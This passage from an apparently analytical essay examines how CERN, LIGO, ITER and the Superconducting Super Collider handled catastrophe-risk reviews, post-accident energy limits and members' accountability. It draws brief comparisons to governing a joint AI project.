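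CERN's 2003 study group accepted that the LHC might produce black holes but said they would evaporate almost immediately. Stephen Hawking had predicted in the 1970s that black holes lose energy as radiation, and that the smallest ones lose it fastest. Most physicists believed him, but nobody had observed the effect. In 2004 William Unruh, one of the theorists whose work had supported the prediction, wrote with Ralf Schützhold that it was still an open question whether real black holes emit this radiation. Unruh later said that the LHC's critics had missed his point, and that physics would have to be very weird for black holes not to evaporate.

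Giddings and Mangano therefore looked for an argument that would work even if Hawking was wrong. Ord and colleagues describe the result as several lines of defence:

- Several different theories imply that a microscopic black hole would decay quickly.
- If it did not decay, it should at least keep its electric charge. Ordinary matter would slow a charged black hole, so the Earth would already have trapped many that cosmic rays had made, and it has survived them. A black hole would therefore be a new danger only if it could lose its charge without evaporating. This is unlikely because, as the CERN Scientific Policy Committee explains, very similar physics governs both processes.
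- If a black hole was both stable and neutral, it would pass through atoms, which are mostly empty space, and rarely hit anything it could absorb. With seven or more dimensions, counting time as one, it would need at least about six billion years to threaten the Earth, and the Sun will probably have engulfed the planet by then.

With five or six dimensions, a black hole could grow much faster, taking as little as about 300,000 years with five. For these cases, Giddings and Mangano turned to white dwarfs, the dense remains of dead stars. A white dwarf can trap a fast black hole that would fly straight through the Earth. If black holes were dangerous, those made by cosmic rays would have destroyed such stars long before they reached their present ages. Strong magnetic fields can weaken incoming cosmic rays, so not every white dwarf is good evidence, but Giddings and Mangano found eight with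 a suitable mass, age and magnetic field.

This reply was much better than ridicule because it showed that the danger did not follow even if the critics' main assumption was true. The case against strangelets had also become stronger, since seven years of RHIC data supported a theory in which strangelets become less likely as collision energy rises. The LHC should therefore be even less likely than RHIC to make one.

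In August 2008 the astrophysicist Rainer Plaga argued that some risk remained. He used a different model, in which black holes could grow quickly, and claimed that very small ones might pass through white dwarfs. Giddings and Mangano answered within three weeks that he had applied the model inconsistently. According to Johnson, they had not responded to his claim about white dwarfs by late 2009. Roberto Casadio and Benjamin Harms, who had devised the model, later co-wrote a paper arguing against catastrophic growth at the LHC, which considerably weakens Plaga's first objection. Plaga did not predict a disaster, and he suggested raising the collider's energy in small steps instead of abandoning it.

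The official wording became more confident at each level of the hierarchy. Giddings and Mangano found no risk "of any significance whatsoever", the Safety Assessment Group wrote of "no conceivable danger", and the Scientific Policy Committee excluded "any possibility" of danger. Johnson fairly objects that the evidence had not grown stronger. But the committee was more careful in the body of its report than in the conclusion, noting that the white-dwarf argument would need more work before anyone applied it to much more powerful colliders. By September, CERN's Director-General was telling the public that "any suggestion that it might present a risk is pure fiction".

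Ellis told colleagues that the best way to end the argument was to get the LHC working. An accident damaged its magnets and delayed it by more than a year, but it has since run without causing a catastrophe. The Earth's survival so far is weak evidence against black holes that would take 300,000 years to grow, so the case for safety still rests on physics and observations of stars.

### What if the safety argument is wrong?

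Ord and colleagues raised a problem that affects every safety report. Suppose that a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. That is the chance if its argument is sound. Since the authors might have made a mistake, the full calculation has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | argument flawed) × P(flawed)

The vertical bar means "given that". A report supplies only the first of these four quantities. Suppose, for illustration, that the argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and that the chance of disaster if it does is 1 in 1,000. The second part of the sum is then 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the report's own figure. It would be just as large if the report's figure were one in a trillion or zero.

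The chance of a serious flaw may be higher than 1 in 10,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would need retraction if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Physicists may make fewer mistakes, but they do make them. In 1954 American weapons designers predicted that the Castle Bravo bomb would yield four to eight megatons. It yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The CERN theorists' paper on RHIC reached its conclusion in about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

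The argument for RHIC's safety also had a gap that the experts who wrote and approved the original reports missed. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed it in 2005, five years after the machine started. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it appears, because even if such disasters were common, every observer would live on a planet that had survived. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this by using evidence about when planets formed, and still found a risk below one in a trillion a year.

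Ord and colleagues show that a tiny probability in a safety report is only as reliable as the argument behind it. Once the stated risk is much smaller than the chance of a serious mistake in that argument, reducing it further achieves almost nothing. Reviewers would do better to have another team repeat the calculation independently, or to find an argument that does not depend on the same assumptions.

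The formula doesn't show that the LHC was dangerous. Faulty arguments often have true conclusions, and an error in the white-dwarf calculation would not make stable black holes any more likely to exist. The hardest number to estimate is the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, and nobody has a reliable way to choose between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. With the other illustrative figures above and a population of 6.5 billion, the first gives an expected loss of 650 lives and the second gives 6.5.

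Ord and colleagues thought it would be too bold to assume a very low figure without a substantive argument, and concluded that the 2008 report should not be the last word. They wanted a group with expertise beyond physics to estimate the missing numbers and decide how much risk was acceptable. They also praised Giddings and Mangano for using several safety arguments, since all of them would have to fail before a disaster was possible. This helps most if the arguments are independent, but Kent noted about RHIC that an unexpected discovery in physics could weaken both the theory and the interpretation of the astronomical evidence.

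Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning would not forbid everything, even though nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They say there is no plausible way for a pencil to do so, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two imaginary risks cancel out. Colliders are different because physicists had described specific ways in which a disaster might happen, however unlikely.

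For AI, the formula matters most when a developer claims that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely. If the developer already put the risk at 1 in 100, an extra 1 in 10 million would make no practical difference. AI developers also lack the physicists' best evidence, which is that collisions like those in the LHC have happened many times in nature. Frontier models have no natural equivalent, so a developer has to rely mainly on its own tests and on experience with weaker models.

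### Why no court decided

Opponents of the LHC sued in several places. In the cases that Johnson followed up to late 2009, no court ruled on whether the machine was safe:

- A Swiss court dismissed a case in 2008 because CERN's treaty with Switzerland gives it immunity from legal proceedings there. It has similar protection in France.
- In Germany, a plaintiff tried to make the government use its membership of CERN to prevent operation at full power. The case failed in the lower courts and was before the Federal Constitutional Court in early 2009.
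- The European Court of Human Rights refused to order a temporary halt, in a short email that gave no reasons.
- In Hawaii, Walter Wagner, who had written the letter about RHIC to *Scientific American*, and Luis Sancho sued the US Department of Energy. They argued that US environmental law required the government to study the LHC's effects before it helped to fund the project. Judge Helen Gillmor ruled that the US role was too small to give her court jurisdiction.

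Gillmor took the plaintiffs seriously, writing that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but suggested that it belonged in politics. CERN's treaties require it to offer arbitration or something similar for private disputes, but they give it so much control over the procedure that Johnson doubts an objector would gain anything by asking for it.

Johnson thinks that a US court could have claimed jurisdiction over CERN itself, because a laboratory in Illinois handles an important part of the LHC's computing. American judges can also stop an activity because it risks lives. A lower court had refused to stop coal mining that might have caused a landslide onto a railway. In 1946 an appeals court overturned that decision, saying that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

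But a judge who accepted such a case would have struggled to decide it. Under one common test, a US court can order a temporary halt if the plaintiffs raise serious questions and would suffer much more without the order than the defendant would with it. The loss of the Earth outweighs a delay to an experiment, so the ruling would depend on whether the scientific questions were serious. The hearing might take place only ten days after the defendant received notice. Ellis doubted that even physicists from other fields could follow the full paper by Giddings and Mangano, and nearly every expert who could explain it had some connection to CERN.

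Johnson proposes that judges examine the people behind a safety report instead of its equations. The judges would consider whether those people had careers at stake, whether their community tolerated dissent, and whether the argument was complicated enough to leave room for wishful thinking. This is a sensible way to decide how much to trust a report. But almost any frontier experiment would look suspicious by these standards, because the experts are nearly always insiders and the arguments are nearly always complicated. A judge would still need another way to tell a dangerous experiment from a safe one.

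Governments that founded an AI laboratory by treaty might give it the same immunity as CERN, which would make it harder to sue than a private AI company. To let anyone outside the laboratory stop a dangerous training run or release, they would have to write that power into the treaty.

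## How did CERN limit the collider's energy after the 2008 accident?

On 19 September 2008, nine days after the first beam, an electrical joint between two of the LHC's magnets failed, and the damage spread to dozens of other magnets. CERN took 14 months to get beams back into the ring. It then ran the collider at half its design energy because engineers could not be sure the remaining joints would survive a higher current.

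### A failed joint

The LHC's magnets bend the protons' paths, and a higher energy requires a stronger current. At the design energy of 7 teraelectronvolts (TeV) per beam, the main magnets carry about 12,000 amperes. The current flows through superconducting cables, which have no electrical resistance while liquid helium keeps them close to absolute zero. If part of a cable warms up and stops superconducting, an event called a quench, the copper around it has to carry the current until the protection system drains the circuit.

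The accident happened with no beam in the machine, while engineers were testing sector 3-4, the only one of the ring's eight sectors that had not yet reached 9,300 amperes. According to *LHC Status* (Myers, 2010), a talk by CERN's director for accelerators, resistance developed in a joint at 8,700 amperes, and an electric arc punctured the helium enclosure. The escaping helium pushed magnets off their supports. CERN's *Follow up of the incident of 19 September 2008 at the LHC* (2008) reports that 53 magnets had to come out of the tunnel, and that soot and scraps of insulation had contaminated the beam pipes. The arc destroyed the faulty joint, so nobody could establish exactly what was wrong with it.

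The helium did so much damage because the relief valves were too small. CERN's *Risk Panel Report* (2009), by a mostly external group of engineers, explains that the designers had planned for a leak of 2 kilograms a second, but the actual leak reached 20. A worse leak was possible, since the arc had broken only two of the four helium lines. CERN therefore raised its "maximum credible incident", the worst failure the design must withstand, to 40 kilograms a second.

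In *CERN MAC Introduction* (Myers, 2009), a talk to CERN's advisers, Myers said most specialists thought the chance of such a leak was close to zero, though nobody had calculated it. The designers had presumably felt just as safe with the original figure, which, like OPERA's estimate of its timing error, covered only the failures someone had imagined.

### The outside panels

CERN published an interim report within a month, and an internal task force under Philippe Lebrun completed the full investigation in 2009. Management also set up two external panels. The first reviewed the new system for detecting quenches and bad joints. CERN's *LHC QPS Review Committee* lists six members, from Fermilab and Brookhaven in the United States, DESY in Germany, and ITER. The second examined the risks of running the LHC again. Eight of its nine members worked outside CERN, three of them at Fermilab, whose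 Tevatron collider was the LHC's main rival.

The risk panel considered anything likely to stop the LHC for more than half a year an unacceptable risk. Both panels advised CERN not to run the main magnets at high current until it had installed and validated the new protection system. The risk panel wanted to allow low currents so engineers could look for other bad joints during the repairs. It judged that the LHC could then run at 5 TeV for up to a year. It also urged CERN to put the quality of the work ahead of the schedule.

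CERN accepted the advice on the protection system but was less cautious about the relief valves. It planned to restart with larger valves on only some of the magnets. The risk panel accepted this for energies up to 5 TeV, but wrote that management should "seriously consider" fitting the rest if the schedule slipped. The restart slipped from mid-September to 20 November 2009, and CERN still went ahead with only 732 of the 1,344 new valves planned for the main bending magnets. The panel could not require CERN to install the rest. By then, however, CERN had reduced the danger by choosing a lower beam energy of 3.5 TeV. The energy stored in the magnets grows with the square of the beam energy, so they hold a quarter as much at 3.5 TeV as at 7 TeV.

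### From 5 TeV to 3.5

CERN lowered the energy because engineers found a second kind of defect in the spring of 2009. Soldering two cables together could leave gaps in the surrounding copper. A joint with such a gap works normally while it is cold, but in a quench the current has to pass through a short length of bare cable, which can melt. The protection system could not drain the circuit fast enough to prevent this, so CERN had to repair the joints or limit the current.

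By August, Myers and his colleagues could either repair the bad joints and run at 5 TeV, which meant warming up several sectors and delaying physics until 2010, or start sooner at an energy the existing joints could withstand. The worst joint in the five sectors they had measured at room temperature had an excess resistance of 53 micro-ohms (millionths of an ohm). Their simulations suggested that a joint was safe up to 120 micro-ohms at 3.5 TeV, but only up to 67 at 5 TeV. They chose 3.5 TeV, which gave a safety factor of more than two.

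In August 2009, CERN still said it would later move towards 5 TeV (*LHC to run at 3.5 TeV for early part of 2009-2010 run*, 2009). By March 2010, engineers had lowered their estimate of the highest safe joint resistance at 5 TeV to about 43 micro-ohms, which was below the resistance of the worst joint they had measured. The estimate used pessimistic assumptions, but it shows how quickly the risk panel's advice had become outdated. The panel had approved 5 TeV before anyone knew how common the gaps in the copper were.

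CERN dropped its plan to move to 5 TeV at its annual workshop in Chamonix in January 2010. Limited repairs for 5 TeV might have taken nearly as long as preparing the whole machine for 7 TeV. *Outcome from Chamonix* (Myers, 2010) announced that the LHC would run at 3.5 TeV for 18 to 24 months, then undergo all the repairs in a single shutdown.

### Was 4 TeV worth the risk?

The question came up again a year later, when the collider had run well and physicists wanted more energy to search for new particles. CERN's *Chamonix 2011 Workshop on LHC Performance* (2011) contains a calculation by Arjan Verweij, a CERN engineer, of the chance that a joint would burn through. Each quench of a main bending magnet can heat four nearby joints. He estimated the chance that one of them would fail, which can be multiplied by the number of quenches in a year. There had been about 20 in 2010, so his figures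 give:

| Energy per beam | Chance of failure per quench | Chance per year with 20 quenches |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 TeV | 0.0026% | 0.05%, or about 1 in 1,900 |
| 4 TeV | 0.013% | 0.26%, or about 1 in 385 |
| 4.5 TeV | 0.19% | 3.8%, or about 1 in 26 |

The risk rises steeply at 4.5 TeV partly because the protection system would have to drain the circuit more slowly, so a bad joint would carry the current for longer. Mike Koratzinos, another CERN engineer, suggested 0.1% a year as an acceptable risk, though he invited readers to use their own figure. By Verweij's numbers, the LHC could have 38 quenches a year at 3.5 TeV before it exceeded that level, but only seven at 4 TeV.

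Engineers expected that a failed joint would stop the machine for eight to 12 months, even with the improvements since 2008, and severely damage CERN's reputation. Running at 4 TeV would bring a gain equivalent to about 30% more collisions. ATLAS's representatives had come to the workshop to argue for a higher energy, but their leader, Fabiola Gianotti, concluded that 4 TeV would bring more risk than gain.

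If the figures are taken at face value, 4 TeV was the better choice. The higher energy would have added about 0.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of losing up to 12 months, an expected loss of less than a day. A 30% gain over the roughly 135 days that CERN planned for high-intensity running would have been equivalent to about 40 extra days. The decision to stay at 3.5 TeV therefore makes sense only if CERN valued its reputation very highly or did not fully trust the probabilities.

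CERN had good reason to distrust them. Engineers had accurately measured only 134 of about 10,000 copper joints, and Koratzinos thought the sample was probably biased. The engineers also didn't know whether the joints were getting worse over time. Ord and colleagues had raised the same problem with catastrophe reviews.

### Who had the final word?

The engineers at Chamonix could only make recommendations. Myers (2011) told them in *Chamonix 2011 Proposals for Decisions* that CERN's Directorate would make the final decision after hearing from the Machine Advisory Committee, whose eight core members all came from accelerator laboratories outside CERN. On 28 January, Myers proposed staying at 3.5 TeV. CERN (2011) announced the decision on 31 January, the same day the committee delivered its report.

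The decision was competent and quick, but only partly independent. Myers, one of CERN's directors, had commissioned the risk panel, chaired the workshop and drafted the proposal. The outside experts could advise him but not overrule him. CERN also had not adopted a risk threshold beforehand, since the 0.1% level was one engineer's suggestion. However, it published the calculations and objections in the workshop's proceedings, where outsiders could read them.

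### A limit, a test and a date

CERN also identified a test that might persuade it to raise the limit. According to CERN's *Outcome of Chamonix, MAC, Directorate* (2011), engineers would develop the test, called the thermal amplifier, during 2011 and use it in the technical stop that winter. Management would then decide on the energy for 2012.

For this test, engineers would keep a sector slightly too warm to superconduct and send pulses of about 3,000 amperes through the copper. A bad joint, unlike a good one, would heat up until its resistance rose about a hundredfold, making it easy to find. In a laboratory trial, a joint with a defect of about 50 micro-ohms began to overheat uncontrollably after about 30 pulses. The test would reproduce this dangerous overheating while the magnets stored very little energy, so a mistake might destroy one joint but would not cause another accident like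 the one in 2008.

CERN's procedure combined a limit on the collider's energy, a named measurement that could justify lifting it, and a scheduled date for deciding again. The limit stayed in force unless management changed it, so a late or inconclusive test would not raise the energy by default. Engineers planned a similar procedure for beam intensity. Before each increase, they would run at the existing level for about ten days, hold a short review and record the decision.

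The 2012 decision followed this plan less closely than it could have. CERN's *LHC to run at 4 TeV per beam in 2012* (2012) announced the increase in February, again after the workshop and a report from the advisory committee. Myers credited two years of experience and "many additional measurements made during 2011". The announcement does not mention the thermal amplifier, so readers could not tell whether CERN had run the test or decided other evidence was enough. An organisation that names a condition in advance should report whether it met that condition, especially if it had good reason to use a different one.

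Engineers had concluded that running at 7 TeV would require adding extra copper to every high-current joint, which was planned for the long shutdown in 2013 and 2014. Even then, the magnets would have to quench many times before they could hold the full current. CERN's *4th report from the LHC performance workshop* (2012) therefore gave an expected energy of about 6.5 TeV for the first years after the shutdown, and the LHC restarted at that energy in 2015.

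### What the delay cost

The LHC reached 6.5 TeV more than six years after the accident, and caution about the joints explains only part of the delay. *Luminosity upgrade plans for the LHC* (Brüning, 2011) sets out the plan from early 2010, which was to repair the joints in 2012 and run at 6.5 TeV in 2013. CERN then postponed the shutdown by a year, largely to keep collecting data. In July 2012, during that extra year, the experiments announced the discovery of the Higgs boson from collisions at 3.5 and 4 TeV.

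CERN could wait partly because no rival was about to overtake it. The Tevatron competed with the LHC on some measurements, but it reached only about 1 TeV per beam, much less than the LHC did even at half its design energy. An AI developer that holds back a model for a year may find that a competitor has released a stronger one.

CERN was also the machine's only operator, so it could keep the current low for as long as it liked and lower it again if engineers found another defect. An AI consortium could restrict a hosted model in the same way, as a form of staged release, but not weights its members already held.

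Model developers would find CERN's measurements harder to copy. Engineers can measure the resistance of a joint, and CERN had checked its simulations by overheating defective joints in a laboratory. Nobody has an equally reliable way to work out a safe level of access from a model's test scores.

CERN also had its own reason to be cautious, because a second accident would have left it without a collider for most of a year. This gave outsiders some grounds to trust its decision, even though its managers had final authority. When a developer releases a dangerous model, other people may bear most of the harm, so the developer's willingness to take a risk is much weaker evidence that the risk is acceptable.

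## What holds members to their promises?

CERN could cap the LHC's energy because it owned the machine. It has much less control over the detectors, which institutes around the world build and maintain under agreements that no court would enforce. The detectors still work, so the members must have reasons other than the law to keep their promises.

A consortium may have to answer to its funders, who want to know how their money was spent; to its members, who rely on each other's parts and labour; and to people outside the project, who may suffer if it goes wrong. A consortium can satisfy one group while neglecting the others.

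### Promises without legal force

CERN's *Memorandum of Understanding for Maintenance and Operation* (2014) sets out how members share the cost of running an LHC detector. Each funding agency or institute signs it with CERN. It states that it is not legally binding, but that the experiment depends on everyone keeping to it. If a member defaults, the collaboration tries to settle the matter first, followed by the Resources Review Board, on which the funding agencies sit. The memorandum mentions "specific action against the defaulter" without defining it. An agency that wants to leave must give 18 months' notice and negotiate compensation.

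The way members contribute does more than these clauses to make them keep their promises. Institutes mostly promise finished components rather than money. In *Organization and governance of the large LHC experimental collaborations*, Wells (2022) explains that the collaboration credits an institute for the parts it buys and the outside labour it hires, but not for the time of its own staff. If its engineers need an extra year, the institute pays their salaries and gets no extra credit. It must also help to operate and maintain whatever it built, so it has a good reason to build the components well.

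Members share the common running costs in proportion to how many scientists with doctorates each can list as authors. An institute with 20 of a collaboration's 2,000 such authors pays 1% of the bill. To pay less, it would have to take people off the author list, and few physicists would accept that.

The Resources Review Board meets twice a year. In spring, the collaboration reports what it spent and proposes a budget for the following year. Over the summer, the Scrutiny Group, a panel of experts appointed by the board, reviews and challenges the estimates. The board approves the budget in autumn, and at the same meeting the collaboration's resources coordinator must point out any member that has defaulted. If the agencies can't agree on a budget, the previous arrangement continues, so a single agency can't cut off the experiment's funding by refusing to compromise.

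The overdue sums can be small. CERN (2008) reported to the agencies that ATLAS was still owed 1.2 million Swiss francs for shared running costs and 0.8 million for the upkeep of particular parts of the detector.

The board also hears about technical failures. If the experiments committee finds that a component is behind its milestones, the Spokesperson negotiates a new solution and reports it to the board. None of them can dismiss the team responsible, but the team's funding agency will learn of the problem in front of the other agencies.

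A shortage of money during the construction of ATLAS tested these arrangements. According to CERN (2007), the plan that the agencies accepted in October 2002 put the extra cost of completing the detector at 68.2 million francs, about a seventh of the original budget, ignoring inflation. The agencies committed 46.5 million in new money, about two-thirds of that. Jenni, then ATLAS's Spokesperson, had told them in an April presentation that ATLAS planned to install an incomplete detector first. The agencies had no legal obligation to pay extra, so their contribution was a respectable result, but the remaining gap shows that a collaboration without a central reserve may have to delay part of its machine.

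On the whole, the LHC experiments are accountable to their funders. Experts check the figures every year, and the funding agencies must approve the budget before the collaboration can spend it.

### How LIGO reviews its members

LIGO examines work as well as money. Each group has its own memorandum with the collaboration, and attachments list the research the group plans for the year. The 2024 bylaws of the LIGO Scientific Collaboration require each group to report every year on what it achieved. A review panel appointed by the Spokesperson compares the report with the previous year's promises and recommends signing the new attachments, signing them after changes, or not signing them. The council can see the results.

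Groups must also pay a yearly fee and do a minimum share of the routine work that keeps the detectors running. The work requirement matters because ambitious scientists would usually rather analyse a black-hole merger than calibrate an instrument.

A group can leave the collaboration in three ways:

| Exit | Reason | Who decides | Right to sign later papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | The group wants to leave | The group | Authors keep it for at least a year |
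| Lapse | Memorandum unsigned for two yearly cycles because the group did not perform | The panel recommends and LIGO's directorate withholds its signature | Lost immediately |
| Expulsion | Wilful or egregious breach of the rules | Two-thirds of the council's votes cast, excluding abstentions | Lost |

In 2015 the collaboration could still expel a group for failing to do its work, according to an earlier version of its *Bylaws*. By 2024 it had separated poor performance from misconduct. Under the newer rule, a group's membership expires if the group fails two reviews, and the group can apply again later. This was a sensible change because a council of colleagues may hesitate to vote out a struggling group, and now nobody has to propose an expulsion.

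The sanction is the loss of authorship and data access, which would leave a young physicist with little to show for years of work. To sign LIGO's papers, a scientist must normally spend at least half of their research time on LIGO, and no less than seven hours a week. Members have free access to the detectors' data, but those who leave may not use anything that LIGO has not made public. They must also leave behind the code and unfinished results they produced for the collaboration.

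The rules don't show how often the panel refuses a signature. The Spokesperson can also accept a smaller contribution in exceptional circumstances, and the threat weakens over time because LIGO eventually publishes much of its data. Still, LIGO has the clearest system of accountability between members, because every group faces the same review each year and knows what it will lose if it fails.

An AI consortium could use access to a hosted model in the same way, and cut off a member that failed to do its share of safety testing, provided the member did not already have the weights.

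### ITER's missing authority

ITER's members had a binding international agreement, which is much stronger on paper than a memorandum. They also agreed to an outside review of the project's management every two years. William Madia, a former director of two US national laboratories, led the 2013 review with two other Americans, according to Fusion Power Associates' *ITER Council Focuses on Management* (2014).

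*Science* (2014) reported that by then the project's estimated cost had tripled since 2006 to at least €16 billion, and its completion date had slipped from 2016 to 2020. A dispute over the design of the reactor's foundations had stopped work on them for eight months.

Much of the criticism concerned divided authority. The central organisation was responsible for the design and technical standards, but the members' domestic agencies placed the contracts. When an agency disagreed with the central managers, it sometimes bypassed them by going to its government's delegates on the ITER Council. Council decisions had to be unanimous, which, according to the review, had a devastating effect on cost and schedule. ITER also had to match the nationalities of its staff to each member's share of the funding, which contributed to top-heavy management.

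Having members supply parts made ITER harder to coordinate. Every member wanted its own companies to gain experience in fusion, so six nations made superconducting cable for the magnets, and Korea and Europe each built part of the vacuum vessel, the chamber that will contain the fusion reaction. A member gets some of what it wants as soon as its factories have learned to make their part. ATLAS also divides its detector among its members, but an institute there gets its main reward when the whole detector works.

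The review blamed the central organisation too. *How to Manage Such a Complex Program* (Claessens, 2020) quotes the review's finding that an academic culture had "often led to protracted debates and impeded rapid progress". According to Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* (2014), the reviewers called the leadership weak. Osamu Motojima, the director-general, said he had sometimes been unable to appoint the best people because of their nationality. Robert Iotti, who chaired the council, replied that Motojima had the power to appoint them but had not always resisted political pressure.

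A 2011 review had already raised many of the same problems, but the council failed to act on it. In 2014 Iotti said that this time the council took the warning seriously. It had good reason to, because the United States had threatened more than once to stop paying. In April 2014 Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the subcommittee that funded the US contribution, said she might cut all $150 million that the government had requested for the next year.

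### What the reforms changed

ITER (2014) announced that the council had unanimously approved reforms in response to every recommendation. In March 2015 it appointed Bernard Bigot to replace Motojima and endorsed an action plan, as Fusion for Energy's *2014-2015 Progress Report to the Council of the European Union* records. (Fusion for Energy is Europe's domestic agency.)

Bigot set up an executive project board and joint teams in which staff from the centre and the agencies worked on the same problem. In *Pull together for fusion*, he wrote that forming such a team earlier for the vacuum vessel would have saved time and money. In *Under new leadership, the long hunt for emission-free fusion energy rumbles on*, he told E&E News that each day spent waiting for a design or procurement decision cost over $1 million.

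Funders remained sceptical. In April 2016 the European Parliament's budgetary control committee unanimously refused to recommend approving the accounts for Europe's ITER spending, citing overruns, delays and mismanagement (EU Reporter, *MEPs refuse to sign off on budget for ITER nuclear fusion project*, 2016).

The project then fell behind again. Under the 2024 plan, research should start in 2034, the magnets should reach full energy in 2036, and operation with deuterium and tritium, the fuel meant for power plants, should begin in 2039. In October 2025, the European Court of Auditors put Europe's share of the cost at €25.8 billion, up by €4.2 billion, according to *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global market* (Feore, 2026). A reliable total for all seven members is hard to find because each one pays its own suppliers at its own prices. In 2014, US officials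 disagreed on the cost of the American share, with estimates from $3.9 billion to $6.5 billion.

Recent progress has been better. ITER (2025) reported that the project was slightly ahead of the new schedule and had spent less than planned. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reports that engineers installed the sixth of the reactor's nine main sections almost six months early. They lowered the seventh into place in late November, and the last two should follow by mid-2027, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026). The early installation of these sections is real progress, although the new schedule is easier to beat because it added nine years to the project.

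### The Superconducting Super Collider

The Superconducting Super Collider had one dominant funder, the US Department of Energy, and no treaty partners. It was to be an 87-kilometre ring in Texas with nearly three times the LHC's design energy. The estimated cost rose from $4.4 billion in 1987 to more than $8 billion in 1991 and more than $10 billion by 1993, partly because physicists redesigned thousands of magnets with a wider opening for the beam to make the machine more reliable.

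The department and the laboratory also fought over who was in charge. The consortium of universities that already ran Fermilab managed the new laboratory under contract. Officials doubted that academic physicists could control such a large construction project, so the department put its own oversight office on the site. The physicists complained of interference and paperwork, and the officials said they couldn't get reliable figures on cost and progress. In early 1993, congressional auditors reported that the project was over budget and behind schedule. That summer the Energy Secretary, Hazel O'Leary, moved to take construction management away from the universities.

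In October the House of Representatives voted against further funding by about two to one, and Congress cancelled the collider. Poor management was only one reason. Many new members of Congress had promised to cut the deficit, and the end of the Cold War had made national prestige a weaker argument for the project. The government had also counted on well over $1 billion from foreign partners, most of whom had not joined.

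Congress held the project to account but had few options between paying more and abandoning the machine. The agencies that fund an LHC experiment can question a budget line or accept an incomplete detector long before they have to consider cancelling the experiment.

### Did weak central authority cause ITER's delays?

The 2013 review makes a strong case that the lack of anyone with the power to decide caused some of the delays. An eight-month halt over a design dispute is what one would expect when nobody can settle it, and Bigot's figure for the cost per day suggests how expensive such disputes were.

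But divided authority doesn't explain everything that came later. Alain Becoulet, presenting the new plan for ITER, blamed late deliveries, poor quality, problems with the regulator, Covid and unrealistic plans. Physics Today's *ITER appears unstoppable despite recent setbacks* describes defective welds on cooling pipes and misaligned surfaces where sections of the vacuum vessel should meet. A stronger director-general could not have prevented the pandemic and might not have noticed a bad weld in a supplier's factory. Some of these causes are still related to divided authority. Parts from different continents are more likely to fit badly if no single body supervises their manufacture, and a council of governments may prefer an optimistic schedule to an unpopular one.

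ITER's managers also chose to accept some of the delay. They had planned to make the first plasma in 2025 in an incomplete machine. Nuclear Engineering International reports that they abandoned this plan because it would have meant running the reactor with known defects, and that they also changed the planned material for its inner wall from beryllium to tungsten. Like CERN's engineers after 2008, they decided to repair the machine before running it harder.

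The other projects add to the doubt, since a strong centre seems neither necessary nor sufficient for controlling costs. ATLAS has a weaker centre than ITER, with non-binding agreements and a Spokesperson who can't give orders, yet its overrun was modest. The Super Collider had a single government in charge, and its costs still got out of control. The comparison between ATLAS and ITER is rough, because a detector is far cheaper than a fusion reactor and CERN had decades of experience as a host. ITER's particular difficulty was that its centre was responsible for the whole machine while the members controlled the parts, and that any member could block a decision.

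ITER's recent progress fits this view. The project has kept the same seven members and still relies on in-kind contributions, but it now has a more realistic schedule and works more closely with the members' agencies. ITER made both changes, so we can't separate their effects.

An AI consortium whose members supplied chips, data and staff in kind could face the same difficulty. Its director might be responsible for a model's safety while the members controlled the computers engineers needed to test it.

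### When states fall out

Members sometimes want to remove a partner that has delivered everything it promised. After the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, the CERN Council had to decide whether to keep working with Russia, whose institutes had helped build the LHC's detectors. About 1,000 scientists from Russian institutes worked at CERN before the invasion, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine*.

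In March 2022 the Council suspended exchanges of money, materials and staff with Russia and Belarus, along with Russia's observer status. In June it declared that it intended to end the cooperation agreement with Russia when the current term expired. Under the clause cited in the resolution (CERN Council, 2022), the agreement ran for five years and then renewed for another five unless one side gave written notice at least six months beforehand.

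The member states took the final vote on 15 December 2023. CERN's agreement with Belarus ended in June 2024 and the one with Russia on 30 November. Russia had no vote because it was never a member state. CERN only had to decline to renew the agreement, whereas an expulsion might have required it to prove that Russia had broken it. The choice was still painful for those involved. "Something is about to be broken, and it will be hard to repair," one participant told The Geneva Observer for *The Inside Story of How CERN Sanctioned Russia*.

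The long notice softened the effect. Meduza's *Concerning CERN* (2024) reports that scientists from Russian institutes who held CERN passes in mid-2022 could keep working there until the agreement expired, though CERN issued no new passes. Fewer than 500 people were still affected by 2024, and about 90 had moved to institutes elsewhere, which let them continue (Dawn's *500 scientists to be impacted if Europe lab cuts Russia ties*). CERN stressed that the decision did not apply to Russians at institutes in other countries. The same distinction between a scientist and an institute had settled the dispute over author lists.

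CERN also kept its separate agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, north of Moscow. The institute is an international organisation with 16 member countries, and several hundred of the Russia-based scientists at CERN belonged to it. According to CERN's *Support to MPAs who are affiliated to JINR*, the restrictions of March 2022 still apply to the institute, but its participation continues. The exception preserved some scientific contact but made CERN's policy less consistent. Swissinfo reported in *CERN has not completely cut ties with Russia* that Vladimir Putin visited the institute in June 2024 and praised it.

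The experiments had little say in this. When their memoranda conflict with CERN's agreements with states, the agreements prevail, so an institute could still lose its place in ATLAS after keeping every promise it had made to the experiment.

ITER has no comparable option because its rules do not let members expel another member, according to Harici's *Russia stays in ITER nuclear fusion project despite EU sanctions*, which relays a Euronews report. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) describes the dilemma for Brussels, which still relies on Russian expertise and technology for the reactor. Even if the rules allowed expulsion, the remaining members would have to replace whatever Russia had not yet delivered.

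The founders of a joint AI project could borrow the fixed term from CERN's clause. If each member's access to a model expired on a set date, the other members could end it by not renewing it, without having to prove misconduct. But the founders should not copy the clause's automatic renewal, which puts the burden of acting on those who want to stop.

### Accountability to people outside

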